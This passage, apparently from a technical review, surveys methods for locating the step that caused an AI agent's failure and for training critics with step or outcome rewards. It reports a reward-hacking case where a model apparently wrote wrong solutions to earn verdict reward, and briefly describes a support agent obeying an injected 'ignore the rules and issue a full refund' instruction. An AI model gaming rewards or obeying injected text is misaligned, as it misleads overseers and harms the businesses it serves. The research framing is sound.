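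Agreement on the type of mistake can also be poor. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compared original labels for the type of cause with a second set that a model proposed and an author approved. On short factual questions, 119 of 120 labels matched. On tasks where the label depended on evidence from the run, agreement was 0.33 on a similar scale, mostly because failures to carry out a step appeared in the second set as faults in the procedure or the answer format.

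In and colleagues' benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps the disagreement instead of settling it. It ranks the steps in each run by how many experts marked them. A model reads the run three times, and its own ranking depends on how often it blamed each step. The score is

Σ g(k) / log₂(k + 1), divided by the highest sum possible,

where g(k) is larger the more experts marked the step that the model put in place k. A model gets the most credit for putting the steps that everyone blamed at the top. Over the first five places, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted systems and 0.79 on generated ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

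In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made models look incapable because they accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation. *DeFA* notes that even some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. But a score that gives partial credit for several steps can't be compared directly with the share of exact matches, and the models in this test were also newer than GPT-4o. Combining models from different developers raised the scores further, to as much as 0.50 and 0.82, because different models disagreed more than repeated answers from one model did.

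Two experts who blame different steps of a failed run can both be right if correcting either step would have saved it. If only one correction would have worked, one expert is wrong, and further discussion of the log may not reveal which. MP-Bench gives credit in both cases, so it measures how well a model reproduces the range of expert opinion without establishing which opinions are true.

### What a model encodes and what it answers

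Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that name the wrong step still contain information about the right one. They recorded the hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, of seven small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each step in a Who&When log, they used the hidden state at the step's last token. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each step by a weighted sum of these numbers, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

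The probe identified the labelled step more often than any of three prompting methods in all seven models and on both parts of Who&When. For Qwen 7B on generated systems, it was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

They also tried to close the gap by changing the model while it answered. They found some attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, that tended to focus on the labelled step, and others that strongly influenced the answer. Passing the step that the first group focused on most into the second group raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompting method in every model, though accuracy at naming the agent sometimes fell.

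This evidence is too weak to support the word "knows". The probe was trained on labels from the same benchmark, and the prompted model was not. Given Xu and Gao's audit, the probe may have learned what labelled steps tend to look like. Zheng and colleagues compared the probe only with prompting, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much of it came from the model's understanding of the run. A classifier trained on the words of each step would be a useful comparison.

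Jin and colleagues partly address this worry by training their classifier on their own collection of runs and testing it on Who&When, so it couldn't simply learn patterns specific to that benchmark. It reached 45.4% on generated systems and 33.3% on the hand-crafted one. StepFinder, which had the same failed runs to train on but used a numerical summary of the text, reached 22.9% and 19.0%. Using hidden states therefore seems to help, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

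Jin and colleagues found that, before training, the hidden states in a model's last layer barely separated the labelled steps from the rest. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones, the best untrained representations scored 0.17 on the hand-crafted system and 0.03 on generated ones. Training raised these scores to 0.59 and 0.29. A probe can still find useful information in states that look alike overall, but it has to be trained on labels, so the method still depends on whether the labels are right.

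It is also unclear whether large models have the same gap. On generated systems, GPT-5.6 Terra's stated answers were right more often than any of the small models' probes. But Zheng and colleagues did not examine its internal states, so they could not make the same comparison for it.

### Causes that the trace does not show

A probe and a prompted judge both work from the trace, so neither can find a cause that the trace doesn't record. Yang, Li and colleagues studied one such cause in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026). An agent's command passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the intended program, and any of them can change it. For example, an agent might write `console.log("test")` while the program receives `console.log(test)`, without the quotation marks. The trace contains the command the agent wrote and whatever came back, but not the command the program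 received.

Yang and colleagues collected shell commands from developers' everyday work with coding agents. Two annotators classified a sample of commands that had failed with an error message, and agreed on the cause of 102. In 56 of these, the agent wrote a correct command, but the software between the agent and the program changed it. The researchers then gave the traces to Qwen2.5-72B using the judging prompts from Who&When, without a reference answer.

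The all-at-once judge blamed the model for 97 of the 102 failures and didn't correctly identify any of the 56 changed commands. Step-by-step judging identified 29 of them, but also blamed the software in 20 of the other 46 cases, so it did hardly better than chance. These failures are not a random sample of agent failures, so 56 in 102 is not a general rate. Qwen2.5-72B is also an older model, and a stronger judge might recognise some familiar patterns. But it would still have to guess, because the same error message can follow a bad command or a good one that was changed on the way.

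Error messages often indicate the wrong cause. In one test, 15 models had to run a file called "test_app (v2) & more.py". Thirteen of them correctly put the name in quotation marks, but the software removed the marks, which led to an error message that the ampersand was not allowed. These 13 models then revised commands that had been correct. An agent that stored the apparent lesson might avoid ampersands in file names even on systems that handle them properly.

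The reference answer would not have helped a judge much here, because it could show that the run had failed but not what the program had received. Sometimes there is no error message either. Of the commands that ran after Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows had changed their backslashes, 80.7% did the wrong thing without reporting a problem.

Better records can reveal these causes. Yang and colleagues replaced the receiving program with one that only reported what reached it, then checked whether that text meant the same as the original command. They identified 54 of the 56 changed commands this way, without a language model, and wrongly blamed the software only once. Collecting the necessary evidence took only about a tenth of a second per Bash command, but no critic could have recovered it from the original trace.

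## Rerunning a failed attempt from the blamed step

A critique that blames step 3 implies that the attempt would probably have succeeded if that step had been different. A rerun test checks this by changing the step and letting the solver continue. *DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for teams of agents, treats every diagnosis as a hypothesis to test in this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) want this to become the norm. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, they argue that someone who only reads a finished trace can't tell what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it.

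### From a recorded run to a failure rate

Shah illustrates the method with a customer-support agent. A customer's message contains the instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The third step did the damage, but it only carried out a decision made in the second. Causal Agent Replay, Shah's tool, looks for the step to blame as follows:

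1. It records the exact state the agent decided from at each step (its instructions, tools and message history), along with the action and the tool's response.
2. It restores the state just before step k and keeps every earlier step as it was.
3. It asks the same model to decide again at step k, with nothing else changed.
4. It lets the agent continue to the end and scores the outcome.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and calculates how often the run still fails.

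For a run that failed, the effect of step k is

effect(k) = 1 − P(failure | step k redrawn).

Shah reports each effect with a confidence interval, which matters because the number of continuations is usually small. If 12 of 20 continuations succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 39% to 78%. Even if all five of five continuations succeed, the interval runs from 57% to 100%.

Redrawing step k can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time it reaches that step, because the failure rate stays at 100% and the step looks harmless. Shah's tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool's response, edit the history or switch to another model, and any of these might expose such a mistake.

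### The last step that still rescues the run

As the notebook problem showed, early steps look more important than they are, because redrawing one also redraws everything after it. Redrawing the harmless step 2 leads to success 60% of the time, compared with 58% for step 3, the real cause, and 6% for step 4. A developer who considered only effect size would blame step 2. Shah instead blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, the agent is committed to the failure. With 20 continuations per step, redrawing step 4 would succeed about once, too rarely to exclude zero, so the rule would correctly select step 3. But with 200 continuations, it would succeed about twelve times, which is enough to exclude zero, and the rule would select step 4. A developer who uses this rule should therefore also set a minimum effect size, or the diagnosis will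 depend on the number of continuations.

*HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the first step where some replacement, followed by a fresh continuation, leads to success. If this definition is taken literally, step 1 is the root cause in the notebook problem, because the solver would still have a 60% chance of success after a harmless rewording of that step.

The two conventions can disagree even when luck doesn't affect the result. In one run from Canale and Soulis, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its final email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each chose one step and a replacement action for it. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and, as a placebo, five times from its original action.

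| Step and replacement | Models that chose it | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34: look up an order | 3 | 3, 3 and 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42: issue a different refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

If the improvement at step 34 is real, step 34 or an earlier step is to blame under the earliest-step convention, and step 43 is to blame under the latest-step convention. Looking up the order gave the agent a chance to get the rest right, while rewriting the email fixed the result directly. The replacement at step 42 seems to have made the result worse, although five continuations are too few to be sure.

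### Replacing the step with a correct one

Supplying the correct step from outside can avoid the blind spot of redrawing. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to label failed runs automatically. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the trace, any error messages and the true solution, and had it write a small correction for each step in turn. The system continued once after each correction. They labeled the first step whose correction made the run succeed as the decisive error.

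With only one continuation per step, the method can easily blame the wrong step by chance. Suppose it were applied to the notebook problem, and correcting step 1 or step 2 left the solver with its usual 60% chance of success. The search would stop at step 1 in 60% of cases and at step 2 in another 24%, so it would reach step 3, the real cause, only 16% of the time. The risk is smaller, but still present, for tasks that the solver almost always fails. Canale and Soulis selected runs that the agent failed repeatedly, and replaying the agent's own action at a random step still led to success in 27.7% of continuations.

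A replacement can also rescue a run by giving away the answer. At step 2 of the notebook problem, a critic with the solution could write, "Fourteen notebooks would cost 70 euros, so there must be eight pens." The run would then succeed, and the harmless slip about the 75 euros would get the blame. Zhang, Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 not to reveal the complete solution. Canale and Soulis were stricter, allowing only a single tool call and deleting or shortening any free text in it.

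*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a model write three replacements for each step and blames the step if any of them turns failure into success. This is a sensible way to look for a repair, but it assigns blame too easily. If an irrelevant change is followed by success 60% of the time, at least one of three such changes will be followed by success 94% of the time.

Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. They executed the repaired runs only on the coding benchmark. On the other three benchmarks (school mathematics, web questions and medical browsing), a model predicted whether the repair would have worked. These predictions account for 354 of the 555 repairs and don't provide the independent check that makes a rerun worth doing.

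A rerun that actually succeeds can mislead too. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages it opened did not contain the necessary observations. On a fresh attempt, the system gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it had relied on general historical patterns. It still lacked the observations, so the success would not be evidence that a critic had correctly identified the cause of the original failure.

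Luan and colleagues compared ways of repairing 536 failed web tasks. Restarting up to three times repaired 6.9% of them. A single intervention at a step that showed signs of trouble repaired 20.1%, compared with 3.7% at a random step and 1.3% at the last step. This is good evidence for targeted repair, but the agents also received advice suited to the suspected problem, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right step.

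### When two errors share the blame

So far each failure has had one cause. Suppose instead that a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and that each goes wrong with probability q when the model redraws it. Redrawing both lowers the failure rate from 1 to q², so together they account for 1 − q². In Shah's planted test this total was 0.91, which makes q equal to 0.3. How much of the total each step gets depends on what happens to the other one:

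| How the test treats the other step | Effect of one step | With q = 0.3 | Both steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its error in place | 1 − q | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Redraws it as well | q − q² | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Averages the two (Shapley value) | (1 − q²) / 2 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The first test overcounts because both steps get credit for the same rescue, while the second undercounts because the other step has usually come out right already. As q approaches zero, the two steps' effects add up to 2 under the first test and 0 under the second. Only the Shapley values add up to the true total.

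With more than two steps, Shah estimates the value by sampling random orders. For each order, the tool starts with every step free to vary, sets the steps one at a time to what the agent originally did, and records how much each change raises the failure rate. The calculation worked on a problem with a known answer, giving estimates of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faulty steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah validated the tool only on two synthetic models, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

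Two errors can also each be enough to cause the failure. For example, an agent might have to refund two late orders and get both amounts wrong, at steps 10 and 30. Correcting only step 30 leaves the first refund wrong, and correcting only step 10 doesn't help if the agent still makes its mistake at step 30. In a test that allows only one correction, a critic that correctly named both errors would then score zero.

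If the mistakes were random instead of persistent, the latest-step rule would put all the blame on step 10, although the two errors are equally serious. With q = 0.3 again, redrawing step 10 also redraws step 30, and both come out right 49% of the time. Redrawing step 30 alone never succeeds, because the mistake at step 10 remains. The Shapley value gives each step 0.245. If the agent makes both mistakes every time, even the Shapley value is zero for each step, and only correcting the two together reveals the problem. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's test averaged 66 steps, and a run of that length has 2,145 possible pairs of steps.

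### How often models and interventions agree

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested whether a judge can find a fault whose location is known. Their agents answered questions that require several searches, or "hops", each depending on what the last one found. The researchers tampered with the evidence at one hop and let the agent continue. If the final answer was wrong, the judge, a language model, read the trace alongside the correct answer and named the earliest hop where the agent had gone wrong.

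They used two kinds of fault. In the first, the documents were missing, irrelevant, outdated or contained an added false claim, and in the second, a single fact was changed in an otherwise relevant document. They also tried to find the fault by repairing one hop at a time, starting with the first, until the answer was right. One version kept all the other hops as they were, while the other had the agent redo every later hop.

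| Method and fault | Fault at hop 1 | Fault at hop 2 | Fault at hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, bad documents | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair with other hops kept, bad documents | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| Judge, one changed fact | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair with other hops kept, one changed fact | 88% | 59% | not tested |
| Repair with later hops redone, one changed fact | 92% | 14% | not tested |

At every hop, the judge found fewer than half of the faults in bad documents. On a trace with three hops, guessing would be right a third of the time. The judge did better when a single fact had changed, but still missed about half of the second-hop faults. Knowing the right answer was not enough to trace the failure to its source. Each figure is based on only 21 to 91 failures, and each column covers a different set of questions, so small differences between columns mean little.

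The repairs were not a fully reliable way to identify the faulty step either. If a fault at the first hop makes the agent search for the wrong country at the second, correcting only the first leaves the wrong country's documents in the trace, and the answer stays wrong. Repairing a later hop may then fix the answer, so that hop is blamed instead. Redoing the later hops avoids this but probably brings back the confound from the notebook problem. When the test repairs the first hop, the agent also repeats the second search, this time with clean documents, so the first hop is blamed for a fault at the second. This would explain why the method found 92% of first-hop faults but only 14% of second-hop ones.

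In one example, the agent had to name the president of a country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Indonesia. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at the second hop, and the agent reported that it couldn't find the president's name. The judge blamed the third hop. Repairing a hop and redoing the later ones pointed to the first. Only repairing a hop while keeping the others unchanged correctly identified the second. Across all second-hop faults of this kind, however, this last method's lead over the judge could easily be due to chance.

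The labels in AgenTracer come from corrected runs and planted faults. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave eight general-purpose models traces from coding, mathematics and agent tasks, with and without the true solution. With the solution, the models named the labelled step more often in 14 of the 24 comparisons, less often in nine and equally often in one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 11% to 16% on coding, fell from 46% to 38% on mathematics and stayed at 30% on agent tasks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some labels may be on the wrong step because a corrected run succeeded by luck, which could have lowered the scores.

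Canale and Soulis avoid labels by scoring whether a diagnosis leads to a successful repair. Grok 4.7 did best of the thirteen models, raising the success rate by 51 points more than the placebo did, though its lead was within the margin of error. Agreement between models was some evidence of a good diagnosis. Corrections at the step that most other models chose raised success by 48 points, compared with 31 points for corrections elsewhere.

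Four of these models also monitored the same failing runs as they unfolded, without access to the outcome, and could replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success by 31 points as a monitor, compared with 45 when it diagnosed the finished run. Each of the other three did about as well in one role as in the other. Access to the outcome may have helped GPT-6.1 Sol, but so may seeing the rest of the run, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

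A method can agree with published labels much more often than this without diagnosing anything. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. They then looked for actions that made success impossible, by checking whether the correct actions could still produce the required result afterwards. Only 66 of 596 customer-service failures had such an action, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

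In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. No earlier action had ruined the run, so the label marked the point where it stopped. Rerunning the attempt might well identify the same point, because a fresh decision there could still save the task. The last step is therefore often a reasonable answer, but a critic can give it without understanding the run. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its repairs were 17 points less effective than when it chose the step itself.

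### What a rerun costs and when it fails

A thorough search takes a lot of compute. Testing a correction at every step of a 66-step run, with five corrected continuations and five placebo continuations per step, takes 660 continuations for one failure. Zhu, Lai and colleagues reduce the number by finding a successful attempt at the same problem and testing only the steps where the failed attempt diverges from it. Judging a trace usually takes less compute. For second-hop faults with one changed fact, Pothuru and colleagues' judge used about 4,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with 5,750 for a repair that kept the other hops and more than 29,000 for one that redid the later hops.

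Many real actions can't be repeated safely. A rerun might email a customer twice or issue a second refund, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. Luan and colleagues record every response from a model or tool. To replay the steps before the blamed one, they give the system the recorded responses, and the replay stops if any request differs from the original.

After the blamed step, though, the rerun uses the live models and web again. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one for exceeding its rate limit. Replaying a failed run without any repair reproduced the same failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for a complete restart. Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, even at a temperature of zero, which all of these runs used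 and which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

Restoring the environment can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched by checksum and behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that too removed every difference. The final result was the same in all cases, so a developer who checked only the outcome would have missed the problem. Whether such differences would change which step gets blamed is still untested.

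Removing a mistake from an agent's history doesn't undo its effects on the environment. If an agent deletes a file at step 12 and a researcher removes only the record of the deletion, the agent continues as if the file still existed. The rerun may then fail because the history no longer matches the environment, even if the deletion caused the original failure. To test the full effect of step 12, the researcher has to restore the file as well, or restart from before the deletion.

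## Rewarding correct steps, correct results or successful repairs

Rerunning one long failed attempt to find the cause can take hundreds of continuations, and training a model may require judgements on many thousands of attempts. Developers therefore often use signals that are easier to collect. They can pay people to label each step, check only the final answer, or reward a critic when its critique leads to a correct revision. Only the step labels measure whether individual steps are correct, and none of the three methods tests what caused a failure.

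### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares outcome and process supervision on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured how often its final answers were wrong. For each main version, people also read 200 solutions with correct final answers and marked any false steps.

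Some versions imitated solutions written by people. Others started from five worked examples and trained on their own solutions that reached the right answer, much as in STaR. Uesato and colleagues also trained scorers, models that rate solutions and can pick the best of many attempts. Some scorers learned from whether the final answer was right, and others from human labels for each step.

| What the model learned from | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a false step |
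|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained only on results made false steps in reaching more of its right answers. The figures for false steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average across raters. It would be 7.9% counting only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7% counting errors that either saw.

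The outcome-trained scorer did almost as well as the step-trained one when the model had learned from human solutions. Its ratings agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on. This may be because wrong steps rarely lead to the right number in school problems, so checking the steps is a good way to predict the result. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

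The people who labelled the steps could see the reference solution, so their labels were outcome-aware critiques. They marked the first step that was false or that made the correct solution unreachable unless the solver undid it. This rule combines the first error with something close to the decisive error. In the notebook problem, it would select step 2, whose false claim about 75 euros did no harm.

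*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder mathematics and found a clear advantage for step labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A scorer trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent school and competition exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on outcomes and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

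The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. They used the large step-trained scorer in place of human labellers to grade one set of solutions. They then trained small scorers on that same set, using the large scorer's grade for each step, its grade for each whole solution, or a check of the final answer.

Step verdicts worked best at every amount of data, and whole-solution verdicts worked better than answer checks. Unlike the answer check, the large scorer could reject a solution that reached the right answer by false reasoning. Outcome supervision in this experiment therefore approved some bad solutions and did not show where the others went wrong. Lightman and colleagues used the scorers only to choose among finished solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a solver trains on the scorers'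 ratings.

### Labelling steps by continuing from them

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with automatic ones. A model continues a solution several times from each step, and a program checks the final answers. In the simplest version, a step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A scorer trained on these labels then provided rewards for training Mistral-7B. This raised the model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

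These labels measure how likely the solver is to succeed from a step, which is different from whether the step is true. With eight continuations per step, a single success is enough for the step to count as good. In the notebook problem, the false step 2 would almost certainly count as good, because the solver succeeds 58% of the time from there. Step 3, which ruins the solution, would still count as good 39% of the time. On a harder problem, a true step from which the solver succeeds only 5% of the time would count as bad 66% of the time.

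*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the continuations by training a scorer on final results and applying it to partial solutions. It proves that such a scorer, if ideally trained, estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. It marks the first step where the estimate falls sharply relative to its previous value. In the notebook problem, an accurate scorer's estimate would fall by 3% at step 2 and 90% at step 3. The method would therefore identify the decisive error but miss the false claim in step 2.

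ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, tests whether a critic or scorer can find the first error. For each solution, it must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. If a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b its accuracy on sound ones, its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A critic that approves everything scores zero, despite being right about every sound solution.

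Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd's labels and found that it scored 27.8 out of 100 on ProcessBench. When the same model chose among solutions to 500 competition problems, it was right 53.8% of the time on average, compared with 50.2% for the most common answer. A scorer can therefore help a solver get more right answers without being good at finding errors. Some of the low ProcessBench score may come from the difference in conventions, since the benchmark gives credit only for the first error.

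### What results can reveal about steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from results alone does not have to take exponentially more data than learning from step labels. If the training data cover the situations and choices that a good solver would meet at each step, the amount of extra data needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps. The number of possible solutions grows much faster than the number of choices within them. For example, a solution with ten steps and two options at each has 1,024 possible versions but only 20 separate choices.

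The theorem concerns how much information the data contain, but an actual training method may use that information badly. It also assumes that the result of an attempt is the sum of rewards for its steps, which fits a task where the only aim is a right answer. The assumption doesn't fit if each reward is supposed to indicate whether a step is true, because a final-answer check gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer by luck. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect that results can train a strong solver, but a weaker reason to expect that they can train a critic to recognise false steps.

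The paper also proves that changes in the chance of success can serve as step rewards. If V(t) is the chance after step t, the changes add up to

Σ [V(t) − V(t − 1)] = final result − chance at the start.

In the notebook problem, the drops of 0.02, 0.52 and 0.06 add up to the 0.60 chance of a right answer that the solver had after step 1. The chance at the start doesn't depend on what the solver does next, so a solver that maximises these rewards also maximises its chance of a right answer. This supports using the progress reward that Setlur and colleagues proposed, but not using it to test whether a step is true.

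Jia and colleagues tried to learn the truth of steps from results without any continuations. Their starting assumption is that a solution is wrong if any step in it is wrong. After each step t, a scorer estimates the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these estimates into

Σ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ / α),

and pushes the total towards 1 if the final answer was wrong and towards 0 if it was right. The setting α controls how strongly the most suspicious steps dominate.

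Using the highest estimate would be closer to the assumption, but it failed in practice. The last estimate covers the whole solution, including the answer, so the scorer could make useful predictions there and ignore every earlier step. The weighted sum reduces the benefit of doing this. With α = 1 and four steps, a scorer that flags only the last step of a wrong solution gets 0.48, while one that flags the last two gets 0.73.

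Flagging every step would bring the total to 1, but similar early steps also appear in successful solutions, where flags are penalised. The scorer therefore does best by flagging the point where wrong solutions start to differ from right ones. Jia and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the ideal scorer flags exactly the partial solutions that contain an error. The proof requires sound partial solutions to appear often enough in successful attempts. This condition fails for problems the solver never gets right, because even sound opening steps then appear only in failed attempts.

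With the same base model and training solutions, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's labels. It did much better on school problems (65.7) than on the benchmark's hardest set (19.9). Jia and colleagues chose α using the step labels in one of ProcessBench's four parts, so the result relies on some step labels as well as final answers. The method still performed worse than scorers trained on human step labels.

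Right answers reached by false reasoning may explain part of that gap, since they violate the assumption that a successful solution has no errors. In another test, Jia and colleagues counted a solution as sound only if human labellers had found no wrong step in it. Their method then performed nearly as well as a scorer trained directly on step labels. That test used a different model and dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from flawed solutions with right answers.

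### Training a critic that cannot see the answer

A developer can also use the answer to reward a critic without showing it to the critic. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, did this with two rewards. The critic reads a problem and a solution, decides whether the solution is right, and suggests improvements. Its total reward is

1 if the verdict is right + λ × the share of revisions that are right,

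where λ sets the weight of the repair reward. The second part counts only if the original solution was wrong and the critic flagged it. The solver writes eight revisions for each critique, which makes the estimate less dependent on one lucky attempt.

Before using these rewards, Tang and colleagues trained the critics to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, keeping only critiques with correct verdicts. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6% on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. But the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many critiques gave the right verdict after superficial or flawed reasoning, or restated the problem instead of explaining what to change.

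Training with the rewards helped more. Qwen2.5-14B's score on ProcessBench rose from 49.7 before any critic training to 68.0, and a stronger model's rose from 68.8 to 77.1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a smaller scorer trained on step labels, reached 56.5. These results are good evidence that rewards based on outcomes can teach a model to find errors, because Tang and colleagues never told the critics which steps were wrong.

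Hiding the answer probably matters because the critic must then determine whether the solution is wrong, and finding a false step is a reliable way to do so. The critic could instead solve the problem again and compare results, but the comparison alone would not identify the step it must name on ProcessBench.

It is unclear how much the repair reward contributed to these scores. Tang and colleagues trained first on verdicts alone and then on both rewards, but did not test the two stages separately on ProcessBench. When they used the critiques to revise Qwen2.5-14B's solutions, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 21.2% if the second stage included the repair reward and 19.6% if it used verdicts alone for the same time. So the repair reward seems to make critiques somewhat more useful, but verdicts may account for most of the improvement in finding errors. The critiques also grew from about 500 to 3,500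 tokens, and longer checking could have helped.

### When critics are too cautious or too aggressive

A successful revision may seem like the most natural reward for a critic, but it can teach the wrong habit when a developer uses it alone. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three such rewards with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K:

- The first pays 1 if the revised answer is right.
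- The second pays the change in correctness, so it is 1 for a repair and −1 for spoiling a right answer.
- The third pays 1 for a repair and 0.2 for keeping a right answer.

The critics rewarded for a correct revised answer or for the change in correctness became too conservative. They spoiled fewer right answers, but they mostly encouraged the solver to leave its work alone and did not get much better at repairing wrong answers. The reward that depends only on the revised answer gives critics an incentive to do this. The solver was already right 66% of the time, so a critic that approved everything would receive an average reward of 0.66 if the solver kept its answers.

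The reward for corrections had the opposite effect. Suppose a critic believes an answer is right with probability p, and its criticism is as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one. Criticising then pays more than approving whenever

1 − p > 0.2p, or p < 0.83.

The critic earns reward by criticising answers that it rates as probably right. In the experiment, this reward improved repairs but did not effectively reduce the number of right answers that became wrong. With all three rewards, critics got better at recognising either right or wrong solutions and worse at recognising the other kind.

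Xi and colleagues fixed this by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded correct verdicts. The second added a reward for successful repairs, kept a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalised the critic for drifting far from its first-stage version. On competition problems, these critics gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time and brought the solver's accuracy to 48.6%. CTRL, an earlier method that relies on successful repairs, reached 69.3% and 46.1%. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered the new method's figures to 77.7% and 47.3%.

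A verdict reward is noisy too, because a critic that guesses will be right half the time. Suppose a critic finds the real error in 60% of wrong solutions and guesses on the rest. It will give the right verdict on 80% of them, and a quarter of those correct verdicts will be guesses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this noise in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* by adding a reward for successful revisions. This improved both the solver and the critic, even with only one revision per critique.

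One revision is still a weak test of a critique. If one critique gives the solver a 60% chance of success and another gives it 30%, the better critique will receive a higher repair reward only 42% of the time, tie 46% of the time and lose 12% of the time. More revisions reduce this randomness, but they cannot be used to tell whether the critique contained a true diagnosis.

Yang and colleagues also saw a model apparently exploit the verdict reward. The model wrote both the solutions and the critiques, but they rewarded only the critiques, and it seems to have learned to write wrong solutions and label them all wrong. Training worked much better when they used solutions written beforehand, or when they rewarded the model for correct solutions as well as correct verdicts.

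### Repairs that do not need a diagnosis

A false critique can receive even a reliable repair reward, because the solver may ignore the critique and start again. In the notebook problem, a solver that keeps only step 1 will succeed 60% of the time, whichever step the critique identified as wrong. If true diagnoses led to correct revisions 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, a successful revision would multiply the odds that the diagnosis was true by only 1.5.

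In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that repairs can occur without a diagnosis. They gave models stock comments that challenged an answer, asked for a check or expressed support, but contained no information about the problem. After such comments, Qwen3-max changed right answers to wrong ones on 7.0% of a set of biology questions. Its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so it must have changed wrong answers to right ones on about 4.7%. If critics were rewarded for successful repairs, these comments would earn credit for those corrections without identifying any error.

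A critique can also help when it was written about a different attempt. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, then let the larger model revise them. They also reused a single critique of one attempt for all sixteen attempts at the same problem. The table shows how often at least one of the sixteen final answers was right.

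| Critique used | Graduate-level science questions | Instruction-following tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A separate critique for each attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One randomly chosen critique for all attempts | 87.4% | 88.5% |
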